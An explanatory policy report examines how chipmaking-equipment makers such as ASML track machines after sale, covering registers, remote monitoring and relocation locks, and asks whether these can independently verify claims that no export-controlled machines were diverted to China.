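# Tracking export-controlled machines after sale: how toolmakers follow what they ship, and whether this can verify compliance

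## The machines, the export rules and the claim to be checked

Export controls on chipmaking equipment require a company to get government permission before it sends certain machines, parts or technical knowledge abroad. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan run the most important controls, because companies based there make most of the machines. The controls mainly target China. After the sale, a machine stays in use for years in a factory that the exporting government often cannot enter. The government therefore relies heavily on the company that sold the machine to find out whether it is still where it should be.

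The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, has told American officials that it knows the exact location of all 340 it has produced. ASML was responding to an American suspicion that one of them had reached China, which it denies (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). How far this response should reassure someone who distrusts ASML depends on what the rules forbid and exactly what the company is claiming.

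### What the machines do

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Li (2023) describes the cycle in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an explainer on ASML's website. Deposition machines lay a thin film of material on the wafer. The fab coats the film with a light-sensitive layer called resist, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. The light changes the resist chemically so that the fab can wash part of it away. Etching machines then use gases or chemical baths to cut the pattern into the film. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to tune how it conducts electricity, which creates transistors, the switches a chip computes with. The cycle repeats hundreds of times, and going from design to finished chips can take more than three months.

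Five companies, here called toolmakers, hold an estimated 80–85% of the market for this equipment. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, Tokyo Electron is Japanese and ASML is Dutch. The US House Select Committee on the CCP profiled them in its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five in 2024, or 39% of the toolmakers' combined revenue. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives prices from $5–10 million for a simpler machine to nearly $400 million for the most expensive lithography system.

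Lithography gets most of the political attention because it determines how small the transistors can be. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most capable DUV machines, known as immersion machines, use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and hold a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about 14 times shorter, according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. ASML's standard EUV machines print features of 13 nanometres and its newest print features of 8, both too small for DUV machines, according to its *EUV lithography systems*. A leading fab still needs both types, using EUV for the most intricate layers and DUV for the rest.

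AI chips need very dense logic, which EUV prints best. DUV can approach that density through multi-patterning, in which the fab exposes the same layer two to four times to build up finer detail than one exposure allows. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) recounts that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, sold chips of the 7-nanometre generation in 2022 without any EUV machines. The institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC, with as few as 20% of the chips usable. IAPS expects China to produce only 1–2% as many AI chips as American companies in 2026. Even so, the American Enterprise Institute, which argues for tighter controls, estimates that the DUV machines already in China can print the 1.6 million logic dies (the individual pieces cut from a wafer) that Huawei wants for its AI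 chips in 2026.

### Who controls what

The present rules took shape in January 2023, when the United States reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan that some officials preferred to call an "understanding". Each country then wrote its own rules. The deal's exact terms were not public when CSIS published *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*.

In the Netherlands, the exporter applies to Dutch Customs for a licence and the trade minister is responsible, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's explanation when the DUV rules came out. Those rules require no licence for shipments to other EU countries. The government says it decides case by case and that the rules are not an export ban (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). In April 2025 it added some measuring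 and inspection equipment to the controls (Government of the Netherlands, *Klever*, 2025). The table combines the licence position of ASML's machines, mostly from ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), with sales data that the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained.

| Lithography machine | Dutch licence | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Required; sales to China blocked since 2019 | None, by ASML's account |
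| Newer immersion DUV (NXT:2000i and later) | Required since September 2023 | Orders for two leading models fell to zero in 2024 |
| Older immersion DUV (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | Required since September 2024 | Orders for the 1980i nearly tripled from 2023 to 2024 |
| Dry DUV | Outside the immersion rules | 64% of the units ASML sold in 2024 |

The legal question about an EUV machine in China is simple, since none should be there. It is harder for DUV machines, because several hundred are in Chinese fabs, most of them lawfully, and whether a particular machine breaks the rules depends on its model, date of sale, owner and use.

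Under American rules, some machines need a licence for export to China whoever the buyer is. Others need one only if the buyer makes advanced chips or appears on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, keeps this list. It names foreign organisations that BIS has reasonable cause to believe are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against American security or foreign policy interests.

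The United States also claims authority over machines made abroad. Under its foreign direct product rules, an item can fall under American law because its maker used American technology, software or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) sets out such a rule for chip equipment. It covers foreign machines that contain a chip made with American technology, and virtually every complex machine does, according to the House committee. But the bureau's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) excludes 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from some of these licence requirements. Japan has had its own controls on 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, according to the market research firm TrendForce. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press the allies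 to copy the American rules or come under them. The Dutch government formally rejected it in November 2026, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

The same delivery can therefore be a violation for one company and ordinary business for another. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that in 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies already on US restricted lists, while ASML alone sold $2.98 billion. The committee did not allege that any of these sales broke the law. So a Dutch machine in the fab of a US-blacklisted company may not be a diversion in the legal sense.

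### Why the supplier has duties after the sale

American controls still apply after the first delivery. A company may need a licence to re-export a machine, which means shipping it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a single country. A fab that lawfully bought an American machine can break the rules years later by passing it to a listed company in the same city without a licence.

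The toolmaker has no part in such a transfer, but it may well become involved later, because the new owner will want spare parts and repairs. Section 764.2(e) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations bars anyone from selling, moving, financing or otherwise servicing an item with knowledge that a violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur. Immersion DUV machines need specialised maintenance roughly every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute. A toolmaker that learns of a diversion and continues the maintenance can be liable for its own conduct, separately from its customer's. The Bureau's *Part 736* also requires American exporters to document their exports and keep the records.

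The weak point is the "knowledge" standard. BIS expects companies to look into warning signs, but the standard limits a company's responsibility for the end use of its exports, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) points out. In October 2025 the House committee recommended that BIS require location tracking for suitable equipment and routine fab inspections by toolmakers, which suggests that neither was a general obligation at the time.

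The Dutch rules, as the government has described them, apply to exports from the Netherlands. Moving a machine from one Chinese fab to another is not such an export, so any duty on ASML to track it has to come from elsewhere, such as conditions in the individual licence or American law where that applies.

### Five things "not diverted" can mean

Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a place, user or use that its licence or the law does not allow. A company that denies diversion may be making any of five claims, and some can be true while others are false.

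1. No whole machine is in a forbidden country. This is what ASML asserts about its EUV machines and China. A single EUV machine in a Chinese fab would refute it.

2. No controlled parts or modules are there either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes how modules for 54 ion implanters went to SMIC in 2021 and 2022 without the required licences. Applied Materials built them partly in Massachusetts, finished them in South Korea and shipped them to China, where they met an enclosure and a loading unit sent from Singapore. The complete machine first existed inside SMIC's fab.

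3. No machine has passed to another fab or owner without permission. In September 2025 BIS put several Chinese companies on the Entity List, some of them for allegedly supplying controlled chip equipment to SMIC, according to the Congressional Research Service. A change of owner need not involve a truck. The machine can stay bolted to the same floor while the company around it changes hands.

4. No permitted site is putting its machines to a forbidden use. The NXT:1980i is useful for 28-nanometre chips, and Chinese buyers have ordered it in quantity, purportedly for fabs of that kind. It can also make 7-nanometre chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP suspects that some of these machines serve advanced production, though it documents the capability and the surge in orders rather than a particular machine caught at it.

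5. No controlled know-how has leaked. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine, which had yet to produce a working chip, as The Economist relates. ASML replied that it cannot control where former employees work, though confidentiality agreements bind them. Knowledge can also escape without anyone crossing a border, and for that reason American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export").

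These claims differ greatly in the evidence a breach would leave. Lithography machines are large, and the EUV machines number in the hundreds. But each EUV machine contains more than 100,000 parts, so 340 machines contain over 34 million, not counting spares. Most of those parts would not interest a smuggler, but someone has to decide which ones would. Forbidden use does not involve moving any equipment, and an engineer who changes jobs carries nothing that has a serial number.

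### Self-report and verification

A self-report is a party's statement about its own compliance, based on records it controls. Verification lets an outsider who does not trust that party check whether the statement is true. A company that faces heavy penalties has good reason to report accurately, but an outsider may still be unable to tell an honest report from a careful lie.

Even hostile investigations often rely on what companies report about themselves. The House committee spent 11 months investigating the five toolmakers and reached harsh conclusions about their sales to China. But it assumed that the data the companies provided were accurate, and it did not assess whether they had complied with the law. A footnote in its report records that each company told the committee it complied or had adequate procedures for doing so. Checking in person is difficult because American inspectors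 need permission from the Chinese authorities to visit a site in China, as IAPS notes.

A check also has to establish whether what the company has declared is true (correctness) and whether it has declared everything it should have (completeness). Suppose ASML gave an inspector its register, meaning its own list of machines with the location and status of each, and the inspector found the right serial number at every address. The register would be correct, but the inspector would still not know whether it was complete, because visits to the listed addresses cannot reveal a machine kept somewhere else.

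The inspector needs a count from a source other than the register to do that. One candidate is a supplier's delivery records. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only source of mirrors and other critical optics, so its records would put a rough upper limit on the number of EUV machines that could exist, allowing for spares. No comparable limit exists for loose parts or for what engineers remember, and even a perfect count of machines would not show what each one is making.

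Toolmakers track their machines through registers, signals from running machines, service visits and internal access rules, and they control nearly all of this tracking themselves. The question is which of the five claims it could establish for someone who does not trust the supplier.

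## What toolmakers record about the machines they ship

In May 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, made a broader claim than the one about 340 EUV machines. He told the technology news site TechCrunch that ASML tracks every machine it has ever shipped, and that each is either in active use with a monitored customer or back with ASML after dismantling. *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China* (Loizos, 2026) paraphrases his statement and does not define "monitored". To support the claim, ASML would need an unbroken record of every machine from first order to scrapping, and an outsider would need a way to test that record.

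### One machine from order to scrap

Toolmakers do not publish their registers, but selling and exporting any large industrial machine produces a familiar set of documents. The table lists these documents for a machine that needs an export licence. Details vary with the company, contract and country.

| Step | Who creates the record | Who else is likely to hold a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Order and customer screening | The toolmaker checks the buyer, its owners and the intended use against restricted lists; the buyer signs the order | The buyer; the licensing authority, for whatever the application includes |
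| Export licence | The government, on the toolmaker's application | The government |
| Serial number | The toolmaker, during assembly | The buyer; suppliers of major modules have serial numbers of their own |
| Shipment in crates | The toolmaker and its freight company write packing lists and transport documents; exporter and importer file customs declarations | Carriers, insurers and customs offices at both ends |
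| Installation and acceptance | The toolmaker's engineers and the buyer sign that the machine works at a named site | The buyer |
| Software licence | The toolmaker | The buyer |
| Service contract and visits | The toolmaker, or an independent repairer | The machine's owner |
| Upgrades and replaced parts | Whoever does the work | The owner; customs, if parts cross a border |
| Relocation | The owner and the moving company; the toolmaker only if it takes part | Customs, if the machine crosses a border |
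| Resale or refurbishment | Seller, buyer and any broker; the toolmaker only if it takes part | Customs, if the machine crosses a border |
| Dismantling and return | Whoever takes the machine apart | The last owner; a scrap dealer, if there is one |

Outsiders hold copies of most documents until the machine clears customs. From installation onwards, the paperwork passes mainly between the toolmaker and its customer. If the customer later moves the machine to another city or sells it to a neighbour, a government may receive no record of it unless the law or the licence requires one. The toolmaker may find out only when somebody asks it for a part or a repair.

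Screening done at the time of the order can go out of date even if the machine never moves. In autumn 2025 the US Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 under a trade agreement with China. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 notes that the rule would have affected a limited number of its business partners. To work that out, ASML had to check who owned them, and ownership changes when shares are sold. A register that lists the customer's name but not its current owners would miss these changes.

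ASML told American officials that only it can transport its EUV machines, and that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs, The Economist reports. If so, ASML staff would be present when an EUV machine is moved or dismantled, which is when makers of ordinary machines are most likely to lose track of them. The claim is plausible for such large and delicate equipment, but it too comes from ASML.

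### Why toolmakers keep count, and what they count

Toolmakers had commercial reasons to know where their machines were long before the current export controls. In 2025 ASML earned €8.2 billion, a quarter of its sales, from servicing and upgrading machines already at customers' sites, which it calls installed base management. Lam Research (2026) earned $2.47 billion, or 37% of its revenue, from customer support in the quarter to June 2026, though that figure also includes sales of older types of equipment. KLA made $2.7 billion from service in its 2025 financial year, more than three-quarters of it under subscription-like contracts. According to its *2025 annual report*, Applied Materials also gets more than two-thirds of its recurring service and parts revenue from subscriptions.

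Toolmakers need to know a machine's model, condition and address to price a service contract, stock the right spare part or install an upgrade. They also need to know who is using it now, because chipmaking equipment can contain powerful lasers, high voltages and toxic gases, and a maker that discovers a fault has to warn the current user. The law adds the record-keeping and servicing duties already described.

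These motives make a register more believable than a list drawn up only to satisfy a regulator, because errors cost the company money. But the incentive to keep accurate records is strong only while a machine is under contract, and weakens once its owner stops buying service. A diverted machine may well be out of contract, since a new owner with something to hide has good reason to avoid contacting the manufacturer.

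The figures toolmakers give investors are of little use for checking any of this. ASML reports that about 95% of the systems it sold in the last 30 years are still in use. Applied Materials' *Form 10-K* for its 2025 financial year refers to a "large, global installed base". KLA points to growth in its installed base and to longer service lifetimes. Lam said in January 2026 that its base had passed 100,000 chambers, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. A chamber is the sealed vessel in which a machine treats the wafer. One machine can have several, so Lam's figure is not a count of machines.

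Applied also has a partial count. It has connected more than 30,000 etching chambers to its AIx data platform, according to Futurum's analyst note *Applied Materials Q1 FY 2026*. That figure excludes etching chambers that are not on the platform and all of Applied's other kinds of equipment.

An investor can estimate service revenue from a rough total of installed machines. An export-control official would need a record for each machine, with its serial number, model, site, owner and the date someone last confirmed those details. The date is easy to overlook, but without it, an address that an engineer confirmed last week can look the same in a database as one that nobody has checked since 2011.

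### A few hundred EUV machines and thousands of older ones

It is unusually easy to keep an accurate register of EUV machines. ASML is the only maker, it has few customers, and the first machines in its standard EUV line date from 2013, so there are no old paper files to reconstruct. There are 340 machines, few enough for ASML to confirm each entry individually.

Fouquet's later statement covered only EUV machines. In December 2026 he told the programme *Future Proof* that ASML knows where each one is and how it is running, according to *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), a user-posted article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The article gives totals of 314 machines in operation and 26 retired.

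Older machines are much more numerous than EUV machines. ASML sold 418 lithography machines of all types in 2024 and 327 in 2025, which together is more than twice the number of EUV machines it has ever produced. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, a model introduced in the early 1990s, are still working, and the company intends to keep them running until at least 2035. This work includes recovering lost documentation and reverse-engineering its own designs, partly because experienced engineers have retired. The missing documentation concerns how the machines work rather than where they are, but ASML's records of who owns them may also be incomplete.

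ASML says in its annual report that many customers sell systems they no longer need, and that its installed base includes refurbished machines "with new owners in new markets and applications". This is hard to reconcile with Fouquet's statement if he meant it literally, because ASML would have to learn of every resale to ensure that every older machine is with a monitored customer. ASML learns of a resale when it buys the machine back, refurbishes it or signs a service contract with the new owner, but it may not if a fab closes, a broker buys the contents, and the next owner hires an independent engineer to install them.

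ASML sold 27 used lithography machines in 2025 and 38 in 2024. These figures cover only its own sales and don't show how many machines changed hands without its involvement.

The same problem affects the American toolmakers. Applied Materials sells almost entirely through its own sales force, so it should know the first buyer of nearly every machine. But it says it competes for service work with independent companies and with customers who do their own maintenance. A machine in their care can run for years without Applied's engineers needing to visit.

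If about 95% of ASML's machines are still in use, Fouquet's account implies that the other 5% all went back to the company. But some owners probably scrapped old machines themselves or stripped them for parts. Fouquet was answering a question about China and probably meant EUV machines. His statement is credible for those, but applied to ASML's other products it goes well beyond what the company's annual report supports.

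A register also has to record each machine's model correctly, because Dutch licensing rules differ by DUV model. The model can change after delivery, since ASML sells upgrade packages that turn older systems into improved ones. ASML can update the entry when it does the work, but some older DUV machines in China are reportedly being upgraded through the grey market, according to Tom's Hardware. The register could then have the right address and owner but be wrong about what the machine can do. This matters because Chinese fabs are suspected of using permitted machines to make advanced chips.

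### Scrapped machines and loose parts

Retired machines are hard to account for because their parts are often reused. ASML reused 90% of the parts returned from customers and its own factories in 2025, up from 88% the year before, according to its *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation*. Components from one dismantled machine may therefore be spread among several others. To confirm that ASML took apart its 26 retired EUV machines, an inspector would need the serial numbers of their main modules and the later history of each module.

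ASML's 90% reuse rate covers only parts that came back, so it doesn't show how many worn or broken parts stayed with customers or went to repairers or scrap dealers. ASML could have a high reuse rate and still lose track of many components.

Parts can also go missing before they are built into a machine. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. The Economist reports that some industry experts who doubt that a whole EUV machine reached China think related components could have got there through those suppliers or other third parties. ASML's register would not show a part that a supplier sold to someone else. According to The Next Web's *The US says one of ASML's top chip tools is in China*, the American suspicion covers components and transport equipment as well as a complete machine. A flawless list of 340 machines would therefore address only part of that suspicion.

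A full register of parts is probably unrealistic, given how many each EUV machine contains. A shorter register looks more practical, and could cover the mirrors, light sources and wafer stages (the platforms that move the wafer during exposure), which are expensive, hard to copy and few enough to track individually. ASML may already track them, since it has to know which version of a module is in which machine before it can repair or upgrade the machine. Choosing which parts to include would be the difficult part, because an organisation trying to build its own EUV machine might learn a lot from a component that ASML regards as routine.

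### Checking the register against other companies' records

For whole machines, the number ever shipped should equal the number at customers' sites plus the number dismantled, and any difference is the number missing. According to figures attributed to ASML, 340 machines were shipped, of which 314 are at customers' sites and 26 have been dismantled, leaving none missing. But a machine left out of ASML's register would be absent from both sides of the sum, so detecting it requires at least one number from a source other than ASML.

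**Sole suppliers.** An inspector could count Carl Zeiss SMT's deliveries of optics and also those of Trumpf, another German company, which makes the high-power lasers that drive the EUV light source. Neither would give the exact number of machines. If Zeiss had delivered 365 sets of optics for ASML's 340 machines, the extra 25 might be spares, replacements or test units, but one could easily be in a hidden machine. An inspector could rule that out only by matching serial numbers and finding all 25 sets.

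Suppliers' delivery records may not be fully independent of ASML. ASML owns just under a quarter of Carl Zeiss SMT, so a determined sceptic could object to relying on Zeiss's records, although Zeiss would itself take a large legal risk by falsifying deliveries. The check is weaker for DUV machines because ASML owns Cymer, a leading maker of DUV lasers, and would partly be checking itself if the count were based on Cymer's deliveries.

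**Customs entries.** When a machine travels from the Netherlands to Taiwan, the exporter files a declaration with the Dutch government and the importer files one with Taiwan's. Comparing the two could expose a shipment that left for one country and never arrived. But the exporter writes the export declaration, so it is a self-report too, though with penalties for lying. A large machine may also travel in several consignments, so an official looking at one of them may see only parts. Shipments within the EU are a larger gap, since a machine sent from the Netherlands to Ireland crosses no customs border.

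**Freight records.** Carriers and specialist moving companies record the weight, route and recipient of what they carry, and they usually have no stake in whether anyone breaks the export rules on chipmaking machines. Their records could be especially useful for EUV machines, which are too heavy and delicate to send by ordinary means. They are less useful for a DUV machine that a local haulier takes across a Chinese city. Carriers may also discard their files long before a machine wears out.

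**Fab owners' asset lists.** A chipmaker lists its machines for tax, depreciation and insurance, and if the company is publicly traded, its auditors may check a sample of them. This list comes closer than the other documents to showing where a machine is now, though the chipmaker writes it, not the toolmaker. If a fab has sold a machine, its accounts should also identify the buyer, so an inspector knows whom to check next. The list is less reliable if the owner has diverted a machine, because the owner then has good reason to keep listing it.

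How much these records add depends on the machine. For an EUV machine, an inspector could combine records of optics deliveries, imports into a few countries and the asset lists of a few large chipmakers. Hiding a complete machine from all these records would require several companies to make matching false entries. For an old DUV machine that has passed through two brokers and a bankrupt fab, some of the companies that held records may no longer exist.

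A private auditor would struggle to collect the documents, because Zeiss, the carriers and the chipmakers treat them as commercial secrets and keep them in several countries. A government could demand some of them from companies under its own jurisdiction, but matching the records for every EUV machine would take cooperation between the Netherlands, Germany and the places where the machines operate. Even then, the combined records would give only each machine's last recorded location.

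## Remote monitoring, relocation locks and remote shutdown

If a machine is still connected to its maker, its own data can confirm its recorded location every day without anyone visiting the fab. ASML relied on this when the US government suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. In a document given to officials in Washington, ASML said it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across its EUV machines, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). ASML also said in the document that the machines communicate with it continuously and that customers cannot dismantle, move and reinstall one without its direct help, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*.

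ASML attributes the difficulty of moving a machine to special handling procedures, so this obstacle does not depend on the signal. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels on several planes. According to DutchNews (2026), ASML argues that it would be close to impossible to move one unnoticed, let alone run it. This argument is persuasive if the new owner wants to make chips, but less so if they want to take the machine apart and study it, because they would not need to get it working again.

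### What a connected machine sends

Gerhardt (2025), a system engineer at ASML, describes how the company connects to its machines in *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*, a set of slides for an industry conference. Since 2005 ASML has used secureWISE, a private network for remote access to chipmaking equipment, which supports all of its machines. Data passes from the fab through secureWISE to ASML's service network. ASML uses this connection to monitor performance around the clock, predict failures, improve customers' output and deliver software patches. The volume of machine data has tripled in ten years.

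ASML's engineers can download files on demand or on a schedule, run automated performance checks and view a machine's screen remotely. They can take control of that screen only if the fab's operator approves. A separate function lets them send authorised commands to the machine. Gerhardt gives no reporting interval, so "continuously" could mean every second or every few minutes, though the difference hardly matters for locating a 180-tonne machine.

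The network belongs to PDF Solutions, an American software company. It connects tens of thousands of machines from more than 100 makers at over 300 manufacturing sites, according to Abegglen (2025). Transfers can run at set times or when an event triggers them, and the system logs them. PDF Solutions' *Addressing Semiconductor Cybersecurity Challenges Through Industry Standards and Secure Frameworks* says the network keeps machines off the public internet and routes makers' connections through a single gateway.

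Those logs could help an outside inspector. If the fab, PDF Solutions and ASML each recorded the same connections, the inspector could compare the three records, which together would be stronger evidence than ASML's alone. But PDF Solutions earns money from the toolmakers, and Gerhardt describes ASML's version of the system as "on-prem", meaning it runs on equipment at the users' own sites. It is unclear how much of the record is outside ASML's control.

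### What a live signal can show

A live signal shows that a machine is switched on and connected. ASML can infer the machine's location from the fab whose gateway carries the data, but this does not measure its position directly. If a machine that ASML installed in Taiwan has reported through the same fab every day for a year, it is very probably still there. A skilled adversary might try to imitate a missing machine's signal, but the imitation would have to stay consistent with everything ASML knew about that machine, including what ASML's engineers found when they serviced it.

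The signal is less informative about how a machine is used. Performance data can show how hard the machine is working, but the fab supplies the pattern it prints and the settings for each layer. ASML might notice that an older DUV machine was running in a way typical of multi-patterning, which needs very precise alignment between exposures. But the fab could have a lawful reason for running it that way, and the machine's health data would not show who bought the finished chips.

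Toolmakers probably learn the most about customers that regulators have little reason to worry about. Fabs have long shared equipment data with toolmakers to start up new machines and diagnose faults. For processes below 10 nanometres, chipmakers now have to work closely with equipment and material suppliers to get good yields, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Zero-Trust Data Sharing Architectures Redefining Chip Manufacturing*. A fab secretly making advanced chips on permitted machines would benefit from the same help, but asking for it could expose what it was doing.

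Signs of tampering are also ambiguous. Opening a machine without permission may cause a fault or an unexplained stop, which ASML could see, but taking a spare mirror from a shelf causes neither, because the spare was never part of a running machine.

Remote monitoring can cover at most the 314 EUV machines in operation. The 26 decommissioned machines send no data, and normal data from the operating machines could not reveal another machine that someone had kept off the network from the start.

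ASML also controls the screens that display the signals, so an outsider who sees only a summary is still relying on ASML's own account. In a surprise test, an inspector inside a fab could pick a machine, note what it was doing, and ask ASML's staff in another country to describe its status at that moment. A correct answer would show that the link to that machine was real, and repeating the test at several fabs would make it much harder to keep up a fabricated display.

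### Why many fabs limit the connection

ASML can monitor a machine only if the customer lets data leave the fab. Fabs still set the security terms, but they increasingly expect toolmakers to prove that equipment stays secure throughout its life, according to *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof* by SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association.

Fabs have good reasons to be careful about giving equipment makers remote access. Makers often need high-level access to maintain a machine, and an attacker who takes over a maker's account gets the same access. The fab may also be unable to see everything the maker does. SEMI's *Securing Fab Data* ranks this access among the greatest risks a fab faces. SEMI's *Breaking Point* points out that many machines stay in service for decades with operating systems that nobody can patch. Fabs are also reluctant to stop production for updates.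 A fab has trade secrets to protect too, and the maker probably sells to its competitors.

According to PDF Solutions, the industry believed for more than two decades that secure remote access was impossible. The company sells secure remote access, so it has an incentive to exaggerate this belief, but the caution it describes is consistent with SEMI's account.

A Chinese fab under American restrictions has another reason to disconnect, because it may suspect that its data will reach the governments restricting it. ASML's detection claim covers EUV machines, which are all supposed to be outside China. Gerhardt's slides show that the network also supports DUV machines, but this does not prove that their owners have allowed the connection. For the several hundred DUV machines in Chinese fabs, the signal could therefore be missing in many lawful cases.

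### When the signal stops

Silence has several possible causes, and the signal alone cannot distinguish them. ASML would have to look at what else happened.

| Possible reason for silence | What else ASML would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Outage at the fab or on the network | Other machines at the site go silent too, and the signal later returns from the same place |
| Fault at ASML's end | Machines at many unrelated sites go silent together |
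| Customer blocks the connection | The customer explains the policy and still orders parts and maintenance |
| Storage or decommissioning | Dated paperwork, and a machine or modules that someone can inspect |
| Diversion | The silence lasts, explanations do not check out, and nobody can see the machine |

The fault can be at the maker's end. Heise online's *Cleanrooms also affected* reports that ASML once had an IT failure that apparently affected its sites worldwide and lasted until a Friday evening. A similar failure in its monitoring systems could stop reports arriving from machines that had never moved.

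False alarms could be common even with a small fleet. If each of the 314 EUV machines lost its connection once a year, ASML would receive about six alerts a week, and all of them might be harmless. The length of an outage is a better indicator of diversion than the outage itself. Dismantling, packing and flying out an EUV machine takes far longer than an ordinary outage lasts, so an hour offline is almost no evidence of diversion, whereas several weeks offline need an explanation. Moving an older machine that fits on a lorry causes a shorter outage.

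ASML can detect when a machine loses its connection, but that is only the first step of a check. To judge the system, an outsider would need a list of every long interruption, with the explanation ASML accepted and the evidence for it. A claim that no EUV machine had ever gone missing would be more credible if it came with records of 50 interruptions than with none.

### Relocation locks on Japanese machine tools

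Machine tools cut metal into precise shapes, and the same tool can make parts for cars or for weapons. An owner can defeat remote monitoring by disconnecting the machine, but Japanese toolmakers have a relocation lock that works without a permanent link to the maker. The lock detects that someone has moved the machine and stops it from running until the maker releases it.

*Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA), reproduces a warning label for these machines. According to the label, the lock stops the machine when someone relocates it or when vibration exceeds a set limit, so the user should contact the maker's service office before any move. An earthquake or a bump from a forklift could presumably also trip the lock.

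Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set out what a relocation lock must do in *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010), a notice on export licences for machine tools. The maker must guarantee that the lock reliably detects a move from the floor where the machine was first installed, even to another floor of the same building. The maker keeps the password or other release code. When a user asks for the code, the maker must get the exporter's consent before releasing it, and the exporter must check whether the user has broken its written undertakings.

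DMG MORI, a large machine tool maker, says in *Export Control* that it equips all its machines with a GPS-based lock. Before a lock is released, export-control staff register the coordinates of the planned site and the name of the employee who will go there. That employee takes a GPS reading on site, and the machine starts only if the reading matches the registered coordinates. This gives the company a record of when and where each release took place, which a password read out over the telephone would not.

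### How export licensing encouraged the locks

The locks spread after international inspectors working in Libya in late 2003 and early 2004 found a precision measuring device from the Japanese company Mitutoyo at a site that had belonged to the country's nuclear weapons programme. Mitutoyo had sent the device to its Malaysian subsidiary, which sold it on, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation. A court convicted four former Mitutoyo executives in June 2007, and police raided another machine tool company, Horkos, the following year (Toki and Lieggi, 2008).

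By December 2007 Yamazaki Mazak was fitting locks to every new machine it made. American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007) quotes the head of Mazak's American business, who acknowledged that some customers might be reluctant to buy a machine with a lock.

METI gave companies an incentive to use relocation locks. A buyer of a controlled machine tool normally had to promise to get the exporter's consent before moving it, even within one country. Under the 2010 notice, which replaced a similar one from 2009, a buyer whose machine had a lock could move it within the country without that consent, as long as ownership and the right to use it stayed the same. Resale and re-export still needed consent. In 2025, for some destinations, METI also made machine tools with locks eligible for a bulk licence, which covers many shipments (METI's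 *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025)).

In March 2014 METI also made locks compulsory on controlled machines that exporters sent to dealers as stock for a group of destinations. An exporter selling to stock may not know who the final user will be. In *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), the industry body CISTEC asked the ministry to exempt seven Asian markets, including Taiwan, Singapore and Vietnam. Its members complained that a lock made small lathes uncompetitive on price, and that companies without a local service network had to send someone from Japan to enter the password. According to the letter, METI introduced the rule because undertakings were repeatedly broken. CISTEC did not deny the breaches but wanted METI to punish the dealers responsible.

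The undertakings still matter because METI cannot learn from a lock who owns a machine. If a user breaks an undertaking, METI may block its next purchase and the user may lose service even for its other machines, according to JMTBA's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024). JMTBA's *Respond to end-users of machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) also tells dealers to check, when they visit a customer for other reasons, that the machine is still there and has the same user.

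In *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), the industry bodies JMTBA and CISTEC asked METI to rely more heavily on the locks. They conceded that machine tools accounted for most breaches of user undertakings, but argued that an unauthorised move should not count as a breach if the lock had stopped the machine, because nobody could put it to a forbidden use in that state. The exporter would submit three photographs as proof, showing the whole machine, the status of the lock and the serial number.

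The letter is indirect evidence that locks stop machines in practice, since the industry is unlikely to have asked for a procedure it never expected to use. The photographs would be weaker evidence, because they show the state of one machine on one day. The exporter gets them only if someone reports the move, and the maker cannot photograph a locked machine that its owner has hidden.

### Controlled machine tools that reached forbidden users

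There are no public figures on how many diversions relocation locks have prevented. The documented cases are mostly failures of export control, and investigators seldom report whether the machine had a lock.

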